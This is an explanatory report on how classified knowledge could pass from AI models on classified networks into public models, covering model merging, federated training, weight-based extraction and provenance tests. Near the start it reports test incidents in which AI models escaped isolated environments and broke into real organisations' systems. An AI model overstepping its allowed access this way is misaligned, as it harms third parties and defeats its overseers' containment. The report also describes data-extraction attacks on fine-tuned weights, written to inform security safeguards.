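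Some faults need a fuller description. If the biscuit company's chatbot fails whenever a recipe contains two temperatures, an engineer can invent a recipe with two temperatures, confirm that the chatbot fails on it and give it to a reviewer. The reviewer then reads one page instead of a crash dump of several gigabytes. If the fault appears only with the real recipe, someone has to fix it inside.

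These measures can be combined, but each one slows the vendor down. A company that normally improves its models with millions of live exchanges would receive only a few reviewed reports and a table of codes. People who want the classified model to work better, including its users, are therefore likely to push for sending out more.

### How far isolation can be trusted

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that supposedly isolated test systems had not contained their models. OpenAI reported on July 21 that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models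 went onto the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left an internet connection open, so Claude did not need an unknown flaw to get out. Claude had been told during the tests that it had no internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither company noticed the open connection until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic concludes that someone should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the logs during them.

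The incidents are evidence about how people manage isolation, but they do not show that classified networks leak. The test machines were in a commercial setting where an internet connection was available and a configuration was supposed to block it. A classified network normally has no direct internet connection to leave open by mistake. It uses separate equipment or government-approved encryption, and files cross its boundary only at controlled points. A government official must also authorise the system before it handles secrets. Even SandiaAI Chat, an unclassified tool, underwent penetration testing, and a Sandia Field Office official approved it after receiving a document detailing all the tests.

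An authorised network can still have security flaws. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that the model identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours during a joint exercise with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The unnamed official who spoke to Finley cautioned that the model could not necessarily have exploited the weaknesses in that time. A weakness inside a classified network also may not offer a way out of it. Still, the exercise suggests that a capable model with permission to run software on such a network could reach logs that its users cannot.

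Isolation also doesn't stop officials from choosing to send information out. All four of the July 2025 Pentagon contracts that Biddle describes provide for sharing information in both directions. The companies may receive test data sets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats, partly to inform the "development / release of technologies". The stated hope is that this exchange will allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis. Biddle does not report that anyone has built such a data set from records of classified use. If someone did, it could reach the vendor through an approved transfer even if every network barrier worked as designed.

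## How could a classified checkpoint or adapter end up in a public model?

A classified derivative's weights can leave a network as a file, just as a log or a data set can, but a reviewer can't find secrets by reading them. If a developer starts training from a classified checkpoint, the new model inherits everything the checkpoint contains. Adding part of a derivative's weights to another model's weights weakens the classified knowledge but may not remove it.

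### The arithmetic of a merge

A LoRA adapter adds the product *BA* to a frozen base matrix *W*₀. Merging extends this to several fine-tuned models. The developer subtracts the base weights from each model *i* to get a difference *D*ᵢ, which for an adapter is *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, and adds the differences in chosen proportions:

*W* = *W*₀ + λ₁*D*₁ + λ₂*D*₂ + …

If *D*₁ comes from a classified derivative, it stays in the sum however small λ₁ is, unless another difference cancels it or rounding removes it.

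Suppose the last layer of the biscuit company's model scores two answers, "ten" and "eleven", to the question of how long ginger biscuits bake. The layer represents the question by the numbers 1 and 2. With a semicolon between rows, the base matrix is

*W*₀ = [1.0, 0.5; 0.4, 0.3].

The first row scores "ten" at 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0, and the second scores "eleven" at 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0. The secret recipe adapter has *B* = [0; 1] and *A* = [1, 1], so *BA* = [0, 0; 1, 1], which adds 3 to the score of "eleven". The vendor also has an adapter trained on published cookbooks, [1, 0; 0, 0], which adds 1 to "ten". Merging 0.2 of the first with 0.8 of the second gives

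*W* = [1.8, 0.5; 0.6, 0.5].

| Model | Score of "ten" | Score of "eleven" | Chance of "eleven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
| Base with the whole recipe adapter | 2.0 | 4.0 | 88% |
| Base with 0.2 of the recipe adapter | 2.0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| Base with 0.2 of the recipe adapter and 0.8 of the cookbook adapter | 2.8 | 1.6 | 23% |

The last model is less likely than the base to answer "eleven", so a tester who only asked questions would find no sign of the recipe. But anyone with the base and the cookbook adapter could subtract both from the last model, multiply the remainder by five and recover the recipe adapter exactly. In a large model, the effects of many layers don't add up as neatly, but the subtraction works the same way.

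### Which knowledge survives

Experiments show that averaging models weakens knowledge that only one of them has. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, including 1,000 that all three shared. Its measure of memorisation is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles and about 1.5 on articles that only the others had seen. The average of the three copies scored 0.24 on the shared articles and about 0.66 on articles that only one copy had seen. It had kept almost all of the memorisation of the shared articles, and its memorisation of the others was weaker but still clear.

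In another, more reassuring test, they taught six copies of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews, and planted a different false rule in each, such as a made-up token that always meant a bad review. The average of all six lost almost every rule but classified ordinary reviews better than the separate copies did. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) also reports that shared knowledge survives merging better than unshared knowledge. Merging models trained one after another preserved more than merging models trained in parallel, but unshared knowledge still faded quickly.

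Averaging models can also erase much of a skill that only one of them has. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained copies of a public model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, code and educational text. The public model scored 8.1 on mathematics and the mathematics copy scored 50.4. Plain averaging produced a model that scored 17.5, keeping 22 per cent of the gain. For code, averaging kept 34 per cent.

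A classified fact would be unshared knowledge if a vendor merged one derivative with several public models. It would be shared if the vendor merged several checkpoints from the same classified run, or adapters that different laboratories had trained on copies of the same reports. Vendors also have a reason to keep the proportions small, which would weaken the merged model's knowledge of the fact. *MergeBench* (2025) found that methods with small merging coefficients tend to preserve more of the base model's general knowledge while remaining competitive on the new tasks.

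None of these experiments tested whether a fact survives a merge at a small weight followed by the long training that a commercial model receives. The best evidence on starting from a contaminated checkpoint comes from Li and colleagues, who found that a medical model could keep most of what it had memorised through later fine-tuning. Starting from a contaminated checkpoint is therefore probably more dangerous than a merge at a small weight.

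### How the wrong file could get in

No public case shows a classified checkpoint entering a commercial training run, so the following accidents are inferences from how engineers handle model files.

The simplest way is through a wrong label. If fine-tuning changed all the weights, the derivative has the same layers, matrix shapes and file size as its base model. An engineer could compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the base model's hash. But a mismatch would prove only that the files differ, which is also true of every legitimate later checkpoint. The vendor would need a register of approved hashes and software that rejects any file whose hash isn't listed.

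A public training run could load a classified checkpoint without an engineer choosing it by mistake. After a crash, training software often searches a folder for the newest checkpoint and continues from it. If someone copies a folder out of a classified system to investigate a fault and leaves it where a public run looks for checkpoints, the run may resume from the classified checkpoint.

Checkpoints made for restarting also contain the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software uses to choose each step. With the settings that Shi and colleagues used, the software updates one average *m* from each new gradient *g*, the direction in which a weight should change:

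*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*.

An engineer might replace the classified weights with clean ones but keep the optimizer state. The old gradient average would then count for 0.9 of its size at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and so on. These fractions add up to 9, so the old average would push the clean weights about as far as nine ordinary steps in the old direction. That is probably too little to teach the model a fact, but the saved averages need the same protection as the weights because they come directly from the last classified documents in training.

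A compressed copy is easy to lose track of because its name, format, hash and size all differ from the original's. Engineers make one by rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A 4-bit version is about a quarter the size of a 16-bit one. Rounding can erase small changes in individual weights, but engineers choose compression methods that keep the copy's behavior close to the original's, so a security officer should assume that the copy contains the same facts.

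A vendor might also deliberately transfer weights from a classified copy of its model to the public one. If the classified copy became better at long engineering calculations, the product team would want that improvement in the public model. Merging in the weight difference would take much less computing than repeating the training, but it would also transfer whatever else the copy had learned. It would be safer to describe the improvement and reproduce it with unclassified data.

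### Chandler, a model built by exchanging weights

The three weapons laboratories already exchange model weights, and their prototype is called Chandler. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia leads the project and NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme pays for it. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the project is meant to produce AI models for nuclear deterrence work and shorten modernisation programmes that now take more than a decade.

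The laboratories use federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data without moving the documents. Software called NVFlare collects the copies, averages their weights and sends the result back for the next round. Carlson's slides don't use the name Chandler, but they describe the same laboratories, method and software, and they give the most detailed figures.

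The team began with Meta's Llama models at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and later added Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. It used two data sets. The first contains about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024, just after the Llama models' training data ends. The team used these papers to compare federated training with ordinary training on the same text. Sandia's third of the papers came to 709 million tokens. The second data set is the laboratories' own material, with about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the initial set and uneven amounts at the other two laboratories.

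The published training times come from the scientific papers. Each model trained on the text twice, and the federated runs exchanged weights over eight rounds.

| Model | All papers in one place | Sandia's third only | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Llama, 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| Llama, 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

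The largest model trained faster than the 8-billion version because it had 64 processors instead of four. The federated times may also include waiting for a machine.

A memorandum of understanding between the programme's executives at the three laboratories permits the exchange. Jen Gaudioso, who directs the programme at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that the memorandum combines the laboratories' rules for managing data and transferring weights. The article doesn't mention any right to send weights to a vendor.

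It is not publicly known whether any of the laboratory data were classified. Carlson calls the laboratories' data sets "proprietary", which would fit sensitive unclassified material. *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (Sandia Lab News, 2026) shows the project's leader, Siva Rajamanickam, giving a talk on federated models for "Secure NNSA National Security Data", a phrase that could cover classified or unclassified data.

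The project worked with Nvidia and Flower, the makers of two federated training programs, to reduce the programs' memory use. The papers are useful for such work because engineers who need help with a fault can send the vendor a checkpoint trained only on public text.

### What a weight update reveals

Federated averaging is a merge that the software repeats every round. If *W* is the current model and *D*ᵢ is the change that laboratory *i* makes to it, the next model is

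*W* + *a*₁*D*₁ + *a*₂*D*₂ + *a*₃*D*₃,

where the three shares *a*ᵢ add up to 1. Whoever runs the averaging sees each laboratory's change separately. A laboratory that receives only the average can subtract its own contribution and is left with the weighted sum of the other two. With two participants, it would get the other's change exactly.

Such a change can carry the training text almost directly. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, one simple training step on one example changes *W* by −ηδ*x*ᵀ, where η is the step size and δ measures the error in the layer's output. Every row of that change is a multiple of *x*, so a single non-zero row reveals the input up to its scale. Training on many examples adds their changes together, which makes them much harder to separate. If Sandia passed over its 709 million tokens of papers twice in eight rounds, each update combined the effects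 of about 177 million tokens, so nobody could simply read a document out of one.

The exchange is meant to get facts into the shared model, however, and repeated rounds should preserve a fact known to one laboratory better than a single merge does, because that laboratory keeps teaching the fact for as long as the shared model gets it wrong. Suppose one round of training there closes half the gap between what the model knows about a recipe and full recall, and the other two laboratories' training has no effect on it. Averaging the three models equally reduces this to a sixth of the gap. After eight rounds, (5/6)⁸ of the original gap remains, so the shared model has learned 77 per cent of the recipe. A single merge of three separately trained models would keep about 33 per cent.

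Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, showed how much someone can then extract by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base. They examined 20 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each with an adapter trained on documents that contained false facts about subjects such as baking or Roman concrete. They did not ask about those subjects. They gave each model an opening such as "The", or nothing at all, and scored every possible next token *v* by

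(1 + β) log *p*(*v*) − β log *p*₀(*v*),

where *p* is the fine-tuned model's probability and *p*₀ the base's. They set β to 1, which amplifies whatever fine-tuning made more likely. A second model summarised 50 outputs, and a third graded the summary against the planted facts. In 16 of the 20 cases, the average grade reached the level that requires at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms.

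The method also recovered Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert repeatedly invented by the model that wrote the training documents. She appeared in the outputs for all five subjects, although nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The largest model needed amplification, since plain sampling scored an average of 1.82 out of 5 and the comparison with adjusted settings scored 4.36.

These adapters were at full strength, and each had learned one narrow subject from many similar documents. An adapter trained on a broad archive would be harder to read, and so would a merge. In the biscuit example, setting β to 4 fully reverses the merge that contains only the recipe adapter and restores "eleven" to 88 per cent. When the merge also contains the cookbook adapter, the same setting amplifies both adapters and lowers "eleven" to 12 per cent.

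The comparison uses only the two models' probabilities, which anyone who has downloaded both models can compute. Chandler's bases are already public, so someone with a stolen copy of Chandler could make the comparison. If a base were secret, an attacker might be able to reconstruct its weights from models fine-tuned from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) studies this attack using several LoRA-tuned models that share a base.

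Weights can also reveal what kind of data a model was trained on, even when no passage can be recovered. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a base model and its fine-tuned version to pick public web documents that would train a similar model. On a news classification task, a model trained on their selection was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for random documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the proportions of different subjects in its training data, and its tests included a small GPT-2 model. For a weapons laboratory, a rise in the share of one subject might be sensitive.

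Compressing the updates does not hide them. According to NVIDIA, NVFlare can send them at 16, 8 or 4 bits and restores the original precision before averaging. Encryption can protect updates in transit, but not the facts in the finished model. Sandia Lab News says research will continue on preventing the model from memorising or replicating the shared data, which implies that keeping the documents on site has not solved this problem.

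### Keeping secret knowledge in a separate part

Chandler averages the laboratories' contributions into the same weights, so nobody can cleanly remove one laboratory's contribution later. Other designs keep each contribution in a separate, removable part.

The simplest way to keep classified knowledge separate is to leave the adapter unmerged. Removing it then restores the base model exactly, because training never changed the base. The laboratory could keep one adapter for each group of documents and load only those that a user is cleared for. Back and colleagues found that an invented phone book that overloaded a single adapter could fit in several small ones of the same total size, provided the software always chose the right one. When the software had to choose by comparing the question with research papers, performance fell substantially and could be worse than with a single adapter.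 Engineers who run into this problem have a reason to merge the adapters, which would end the separation.

*FlexOlmo* builds the separation into the model, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. Shi and colleagues gave every data owner a copy of a public model. Each owner added a new expert beside the public one and trained only that expert and its entry in the router. The final model combined the public expert with seven others, each trained on 50 billion tokens, and had 37 billion parameters.

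Deleting an expert and its router entry removes its data completely, since no other weights were trained on that data. When the researchers deleted the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. The separation reduces quality somewhat. A smaller version of *FlexOlmo* with four experts averaged 47.8 on their tests, compared with 51.5 for a conventional model trained on all the data at once, using twice the computing.

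An optional step weakens the guarantee. Each owner can train a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the developers then adjust all the router entries together on those documents. Because the private expert is active during this adjustment, it could slightly influence the entries that remain after its removal. A weapons laboratory would also have to determine whether a list of the public documents most like its secret ones is itself classified.

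While an expert is attached, the model can still leak the data that expert was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted the documents for which at least one of ten attempts closely reproduced the text that followed. The rate was 1.6 per cent for the mathematics model alone and 0.7 per cent for *FlexOlmo*. It was 0.1 per cent for the public model, which was not trained on the mathematics data, apparently because some openings have predictable continuations. Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training for sensitive data, but *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that method unstable and highly sensitive to its settings.

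A developer could instead train one model on everything and confine the secrets to reserved weights. For each document labelled secret, the software would update only the reserved weights, by multiplying the gradient by a mask that is 1 for those weights and 0 for all the others. Deleting the reserved weights would remove what the model had learned from those documents. This separation is less strict than the one in *FlexOlmo*, because the ordinary weights train alongside the reserved ones and may come to depend on them. The method also relies on correct labels, since a secret document without one would train the ordinary weights. Wrong markings contributed to many of the mistaken releases at the National Archives.

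## Can it be proven that one model descends from another?

A vendor that wants to keep classified weights out of its public models has to know where each model file came from. It can keep records as engineers create the files, or it can examine a finished model for statistical traces of its ancestry. Records are more precise, but they depend on honest and complete entries. Statistical tests can work without records, but when a public model and a classified model were built from the same base model, most tests cannot show whether the public model descends from the classified one or only shares its base.

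### Following an adapter through its records

Suppose the biscuit company trains an adapter on its recipe archive. The training software computes separate cryptographic hashes of the base model, the archive and the finished adapter. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes show that two files are identical.

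The company then signs the adapter's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the file and that it has not changed since. The signature does not prove how the company made the adapter, so the training software signs a statement listing the inputs (base model A and archive B) and the output (adapter C). An open framework called in-toto defines a format for such statements.

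Next, an engineer merges the adapter into the base to make model D and compresses D into file E. Each step adds a signed statement. A bill of materials lists the parts of the finished model in one document. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation. Both were originally for inventories of ordinary software and now have fields for AI models and their training data.

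When someone proposes to release E, the vendor's software traces E back to D, D to A and C, and C to archive B. The company has marked B as secret, so the software blocks the release. It should also block any model with a gap in its history, because the missing step could have used the archive.

One more training step would turn a classified checkpoint into a new file with an unrelated hash, so a list of forbidden hashes can catch exact copies of the checkpoint but none of its descendants. Only a signed statement recording the extra step would connect the two files, and an engineer could avoid creating one by running the step outside the recording software. Whoever controls the computer can also sign a false statement.

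Secrecy adds another difficulty, because the statement about archive B would stay on the classified network, where the vendor's release software cannot read it. A laboratory could send out only the hashes, but the hash of a short document can reveal its contents. As with the reward model, a competitor who knew the rest of the ginger recipe could hash it with each of the sixty baking times and see which hash matched. Adding a long, secret random number to each document before hashing it prevents this.

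*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face document no parentage, and that the site's field for naming a base model is optional and unverified. Signed histories of every training step are presumably even rarer than records of parentage. Vendors and laboratories may keep better records internally, but outsiders cannot check them.

Published records can also be wrong, and signing them does not correct their errors. The research group EleutherAI documented its model pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a text collection without duplicates. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found overwhelming statistical evidence that the model had been trained on the version with duplicates.

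### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 9, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models were trained from separate random weights, similar units would be in the same positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's numbering.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test that anyone with both sets of weights can run. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the units' numbering. With four units there are 24 possible pairings, so unrelated models would match perfectly one time in 24. With thousands of units, even a partial match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The result is a p-value, the probability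 that unrelated models would match at least this well.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a mathematics model trained on 750 billion further tokens. It also correctly classified two models as unrelated when they had been trained on the same data from different random starts.

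Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after training, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches two sets of signals within each layer that a shuffle has to rearrange together. It still detected a model's ancestry when they retrained individual feed-forward layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta had probably reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. It has no mathematical guarantee against false alarms, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to what a true p-value would give.

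A newer method, from *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), avoids the numbering problem by multiplying the matrix that leads out of a block of the model by the matrix that leads into it. Shuffling the units between them doesn't change the product. The method then subtracts the part of the product that independently trained models share and compares the rest. On versions of GPT-2 with about 30 million parameters, each of 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated pairs, even when the related model was a compressed or pruned copy.

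Both methods classify a student model as unrelated to its teacher if the student was trained from fresh random weights on the teacher's outputs, so they would miss a leak that passed through text. They are also symmetric, so a high score shows that two models have a common ancestor but not which came first.

### Comparing outputs

Outsiders usually cannot obtain a commercial model's weights, but they can prompt it and examine its output. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same random prompts and counted how often their next tokens matched. They infer descent only if a model matches its suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any of several control models.

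Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 3,000 prompts per model. When the test reported a parent, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. With more prompts, it found more of them but also produced more false alarms, because it detected small similarities that had other causes. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of its positive results were right on the more varied of two benchmarks. They did not test it against developers who deliberately disguise a model.

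Models trained separately on similar text can also resemble each other more than a model resembles its fine-tuned version. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models that EleutherAI had trained separately on nearly the same collection, and found that the models' outputs matched on 79.8 per cent of tokens. The outputs of one of these models and its fine-tuned version matched on only 77.1 per cent. The output test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000.

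Some output tests are designed only to identify a model's family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities that models give to a single token. It reports that the most similar model belonged to the right family in 59.5 per cent of 163 cases, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance. This method could help to identify an unknown chatbot's base model, but it is far too coarse to identify a branch within a family.

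### Traces of the training order

Language models predict recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a model unrelated to a particular training run should show no tendency to follow that run's order. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test for descent. If the biscuit company trained on five shuffled recipes and a suspect model predicted each recipe better than the one before, the chance of a coincidence would be one in 120, because five recipes have 120 possible orders.

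With real models, the tester computes a score for each training example *x*,

*s*(*x*) = log [*p*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)],

where *p* is the suspect model's probability for the example and *p*₀ is that of an unrelated reference model. Dividing by *p*₀ corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. The tester then calculates the rank correlation ρ between the scores and the positions of the examples in the training run. For a small correlation over *n* examples, the strength of the evidence is about

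*t* = ρ√*n*.

A *t* above 3 would occur by chance about once in 740 tests. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand examples give a *t* of 0.3 and a million give 10.

The method gave p-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. In one version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the test could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, although it then needed 256 million tokens of queries.

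The tester needs the original model's training data, in the order it was used, but not the suspected descendant's weights. That model's token probabilities are enough, and the tester can estimate them from the text it produces. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the cost of testing a small commercial OpenAI model at about $180 at May 2025 prices.

### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A watermark could reveal distillation, which comparisons of weights miss. In one common design, the software that runs the teacher uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect it by counting green tokens.

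A student trained on enough of this text may learn to favour green tokens too. Text from a model that never saw the watermark should be about half green. If a share *g* of *T* tokens is green, the difference from one half, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = 2(*g* − 0.5)√*T*.

If 51 per cent of the tokens in a student's text are green, a sample of 10,000 tokens gives a *z* of 2, which is weak evidence. A sample of 100,000 gives 6.3, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. The tester should count each repeated phrase only once, because copies are not independent evidence.

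Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn to write watermarked text but do not reliably keep doing so after further fine-tuning. Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training would also weaken the watermark by replacing many of the tokens. Watermarks can instead be hidden in a model's weights, but Thakur and Khoury cite a survey in which no such scheme reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. Although finding a watermark would be strong evidence of distillation, failing to find one would therefore prove little.

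### When both models share a base

If a laboratory's classified derivative and its vendor's public model share a base, proving that they have a common ancestor does not show that anything leaked. The test has to show that the public model descends from the classified one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a model's descendant from its sibling. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes a method that finds every relative of a model at a chosen level of confidence. Its 2026 results help identify a family of models, but a public model's relatives could include the classified derivative even if the public model does not descend from it.

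Shared base weights can make an innocent public model look almost as similar to the classified derivative as a model built on that derivative. Let *W*₀ be the base weights, *D* the change from classified training and *E* the change from the vendor's own training. The classified derivative is *W*₀ + *D*, an innocent public model is *W*₀ + *E*, and a public model built on the derivative is *W*₀ + *D* + *E*. Suppose *W*₀ has length 100, *D* and *E* each have length 1, and all three are at right angles to one another. The table gives each public model's cosine similarity to the derivative, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

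| Public model | Comparing whole models | After subtracting the base |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent, *W*₀ + *E* | 0.99990 | 0 |
| Built on the derivative, *W*₀ + *D* + *E* | 0.99995 | 0.71 |

Subtracting the base makes the descent obvious. If the vendor's later training were ten times as large, the similarity would fall from 0.71 to 0.10, which is still far higher than chance would produce in a model with billions of weights.

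More similarity than chance would produce does not prove descent, however, because two siblings may have trained on similar text and changed in similar directions. The guarantee in the test by Zhu and colleagues does not apply to siblings either, since they inherit the same numbering of hidden units. A laboratory would have to compare the result with those for other models from the same base that it knows do not descend from the suspected parent. The method could also help with merges, because sampling a merged model's weights preserves the mixture of its parents' weights, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out. Their tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model.

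Another approach uses the classified documents themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) measures how much more probable a set of training documents is under one model than under another. Fine-tuning a model on new documents makes them more probable than they were under its parent, and its descendants inherit much of that increase. The comparison therefore also indicates which model is the parent and which is the child.

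Ogawa and colleagues used this to reconstruct 25 small family trees and identified the right parent in 74 per cent of cases when they had the actual training examples. In a tree of seven models, guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the tester knows every model in the tree and every data set used, and it does not cover merges. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) objects to an earlier method that also needed the fine-tuning data, because a dishonest publisher would not disclose it. A weapons laboratory would already hold the data for its own branch. But a rise in probability could also mean that the public model was trained on leaked copies of the documents or on similar public text.

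The training-order test can separate these explanations if the laboratory uses the order of its classified fine-tuning rather than that of the original pretraining. The base model existed before anyone shuffled the classified documents, so a public model that shares only that base was not trained on them in that order. A correlation with the order would be evidence of descent from the classified run, even if the public model could have learned the same facts elsewhere. Kuditipudi and colleagues say their method applies to a single phase of training, but they did not test it on a small fine-tuning run like this one. An archive of 150 million tokens would supply about 2.3 million passages of 64 tokens. With that many passages, a correlation of 0.01 would give a *t*-statistic of about 15, but a correlation of 0.001 would give only 1.5.

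The closest experiment used three copies of OLMo 2, trained from the same checkpoint on the same 50 billion tokens, each in a different order. The copies differed only in that last phase, much as sibling models built from one base do. The test took 640 tokens written by one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model and compared the text's probability under that copy with its probability under the other two. The median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

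A laboratory could adapt this test by retraining its derivative several times from the base, with the classified documents in a new order each time. If the real derivative consistently assigned a higher probability to the public model's text than the retrained copies did, that would suggest the public model descends from the classified run. The main weakness is that later training can erase the evidence. In experiments with very small models, the test lost its statistical power after fine-tuning on a number of documents equal to 1 per cent of those in the original training run.

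### Who could run the tests

Nobody can send the derivative's weights to the vendor or an outside auditor, so any direct comparison has to happen on the classified network. If the public model is downloadable, the laboratory can bring in a copy. Otherwise the vendor has to deliver the weights, as OpenAI did with o3 at Los Alamos. The vendor may resist handing over an unreleased checkpoint, and a comparison with clean siblings would require several models.

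Sending classified documents to a public chatbot as test questions would itself be a classified spill. The table shows what each test would need and where it could take place.

| Test | What the tester needs | Where it could take place |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after subtracting the base | Derivative, base, public model and clean siblings | Classified network |
| Order of the classified documents | Documents in order, and the public model's weights | Classified network |
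| Text compared with reshuffled copies | Derivative, retrained copies and public model's text | Classified network, with text collected outside |
| Order of harmless documents | Harmless documents in order, and access to the public model | Anywhere |
| Watermark | Key and public model's text | Anywhere |

Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their training data private could disclose the order of only a subset, such as Wikipedia articles. A laboratory would need to prepare by shuffling harmless passages into its classified training data and, after a classification review, releasing their order. An outside auditor could then test a commercial model without seeing any secrets or model weights. With 100,000 passages and a correlation of 0.01, *t* would be about 3.2, so using more passages would strengthen the test. Planted canaries could serve the same purpose with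 less text.

An outside auditor could also practically test for a watermark, because the key is a random number that contains no weapons information. The laboratory would have to give its derivative a key that no other model uses, so that a positive result pointed to the classified branch. It would also have to trust the auditor, since anyone with the key could find the green tokens and replace them.

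None of these ancestry tests can show that a public model is free of classified knowledge. If someone took classified documents out of a laboratory and the vendor trained on them in a new order, the model would contain the secrets without descending from the derivative. The same would be true if the vendor trained on a classified fact that an engineer had written down from memory.

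## What can cleared engineers carry back to their employer?

An engineer who works on a classified network leaves the files behind but remembers some of what was in them. Vendors now provide such engineers as part of their service. OpenAI has promised the Pentagon cleared engineers and safety researchers, and presents them as a safeguard against misuse of its models. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement, which narrows what the engineers are likely to see.

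Engadget reported that OpenAI's cleared researchers would review only selected use cases at the nuclear weapons laboratories, as part of a partnership meant to serve about 15,000 scientists across the national laboratories. A use case describes what a scientist wants the model to do, so a reviewer may learn which problems the laboratories are working on without seeing any answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory did not mention these researchers when it announced the partnership. Neither OpenAI's Pentagon statement nor the laboratory's announcement says whether cleared staff also work on public models.

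### Facts, failures and technique

The risk depends on what an engineer has learned. The table uses the example of a vendor's engineer who has spent some months at the biscuit company's bakery.

| Knowledge | What the engineer learns at the bakery | Would the equivalent in weapons work be classified? | How it could reach a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret facts | Ginger biscuits bake for eleven minutes | Yes | She writes the fact into training data or an answer key |
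| The model's failures | The chatbot goes wrong when it follows home cookbooks | Sometimes, depending on what the failure implies | She chooses different data, tests or filter rules |
| Training technique | Question-and-answer pairs teach a model better than raw recipes | Usually not | She trains the next model the same way |

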